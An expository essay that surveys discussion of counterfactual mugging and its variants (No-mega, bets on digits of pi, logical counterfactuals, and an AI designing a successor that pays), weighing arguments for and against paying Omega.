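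When the coin is ordinary, the argument for paying is that it is good to be the kind of person who pays. As one reader put it, Omega might instead have told you that it would have given you $10,000 if you had been someone who pays, and you would then wish you had been. Another reader gave a more familiar case, in which a lottery company comes to your house with its last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so a neighbour spends $100 of his own money on one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel they owed him the $100. But the comparison is imperfect, because you will see your neighbour again and want him to do you favours in future.

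Readers also imagined an opposite being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If you will meet one of the two, and it is No-mega with probability *p*, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better if *p* is below about 33 per cent. The right policy therefore depends on which beings you expect to meet, although in Nesov's story Omega has already appeared.

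### Paying for a digit

Nesov later replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks you for $100 because it is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid the $100 if it were even.

Omega now has to work out what a person would do if a digit had a value it could not have. Nesov illustrates his solution with the next digit, which is 5. Suppose a computer program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega runs the program unchanged, the program will always pay, because the digit is odd. To learn what the program would do if the digit were even, Omega replaces the part that tests for oddness with the answer "false" and runs the altered program, which does not pay.

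Dai objected that this procedure has no clear limits. He asked how Omega would work out what someone would do if zero were odd, and argued that the result would depend on arbitrary details of Omega's own program. Nesov thought the difference was one of degree. A person's knowledge of the 10,000th digit affects few of her other beliefs, so Omega can replace it fairly cleanly, but her knowledge that 1 is odd affects almost everything she knows about numbers. Dai pointed out that in some cases it is simpler to ask what she would do if somebody told her the digit was even. Omega can answer that by giving her, or a simulation of her, the false information.

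That won't work if she can calculate the digit. A reply to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests comparing proof lengths. A false claim about the digit implies both that she pays and that she refuses, but one conclusion may have a much shorter proof, and Omega could go by that one. Another participant objected that this could penalise someone for a fact about pi. If the digit's parity had a very short proof, a contradiction might be easier to reach than any conclusion about what she would do.

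If Omega can settle these questions, there is a strong argument for paying. The same post imagines an AI system that has to write a successor. The AI cannot compute the millionth digit of pi, but the successor will be able to, and Omega will then make the successor the offer. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay if the digit is even. Writing a successor that pays is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI is willing to bet on digits at all, it should accept, because the bet is worth $4,950 to it. And if the AI should build a successor that pays, it seems that the AI should also pay when it is in the successor's position.

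The successor, however, will see that the digit is even as easily as we see that 2 + 2 = 4, so it will be giving up money for the sake of a situation it knows is contradictory. If it treats all of mathematics this way, it will have to keep its creator's original uncertainty about arithmetic forever and keep making sacrifices for worlds it knows are impossible.

The caring account of probability gives a reason to refuse to pay after learning a digit. On that account, learning how an ordinary coin landed tells you where you are among the possible worlds, and you can go on caring about the others. Learning a digit shows that some worlds you had considered were never possible, so you should stop caring about them. One participant in the discussion similarly thought that the successor should probably not pay. But the account gives different answers for the coin and the digit only if merely possible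 worlds count as places. Someone who believes in a single actual world has nobody in other worlds to care about in either case, so they have as much reason to refuse after an ordinary coin toss as after a calculation.

A symmetrical version of the game is harder to dismiss. Omega asks for $100 whether the digit is odd or even, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid in the opposite case. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 whatever the digit is, and someone who always refuses gains nothing. The person who pays need not value anything in an impossible world, since she receives all of the money in the actual one. Omega only needs a reliable way to judge what she would have done.

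Another worry is that Omega may have chosen the digit dishonestly, by calculating many digits in advance and picking an even one to collect $100. One reader showed how it could even make a fixed result look random. Omega rolls a six-sided die, adds 761, and looks up the digit of pi in that position. Digits 762 to 767 are all 9s, so the result is always odd. At Nesov's stakes, though, paying is still the better policy unless the chance of cheating is above about 98 per cent. If that chance is *r*, the policy of paying is worth (1 − *r*) × $4,950 − *r* × $100. Omega could also cheat with a coin, by making the offer only after seeing tails.

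The argument about the successor implies that it should pay only when the bet concerns a fact its creator was unsure of, even if that fact has since become obvious. An AI that already knew that 2 + 2 = 4 would never have accepted a bet on it, so it would have had no reason to build a successor that paid. This rule is workable for someone designing an AI system, because the design is finished at a particular time. It is less helpful to a person deciding how to act, because no comparable moment exists in her life. She knew almost no mathematics as a child and may have looked up the 10,000th digit yesterday, so she would first have to decide which of her past states of ignorance to use.
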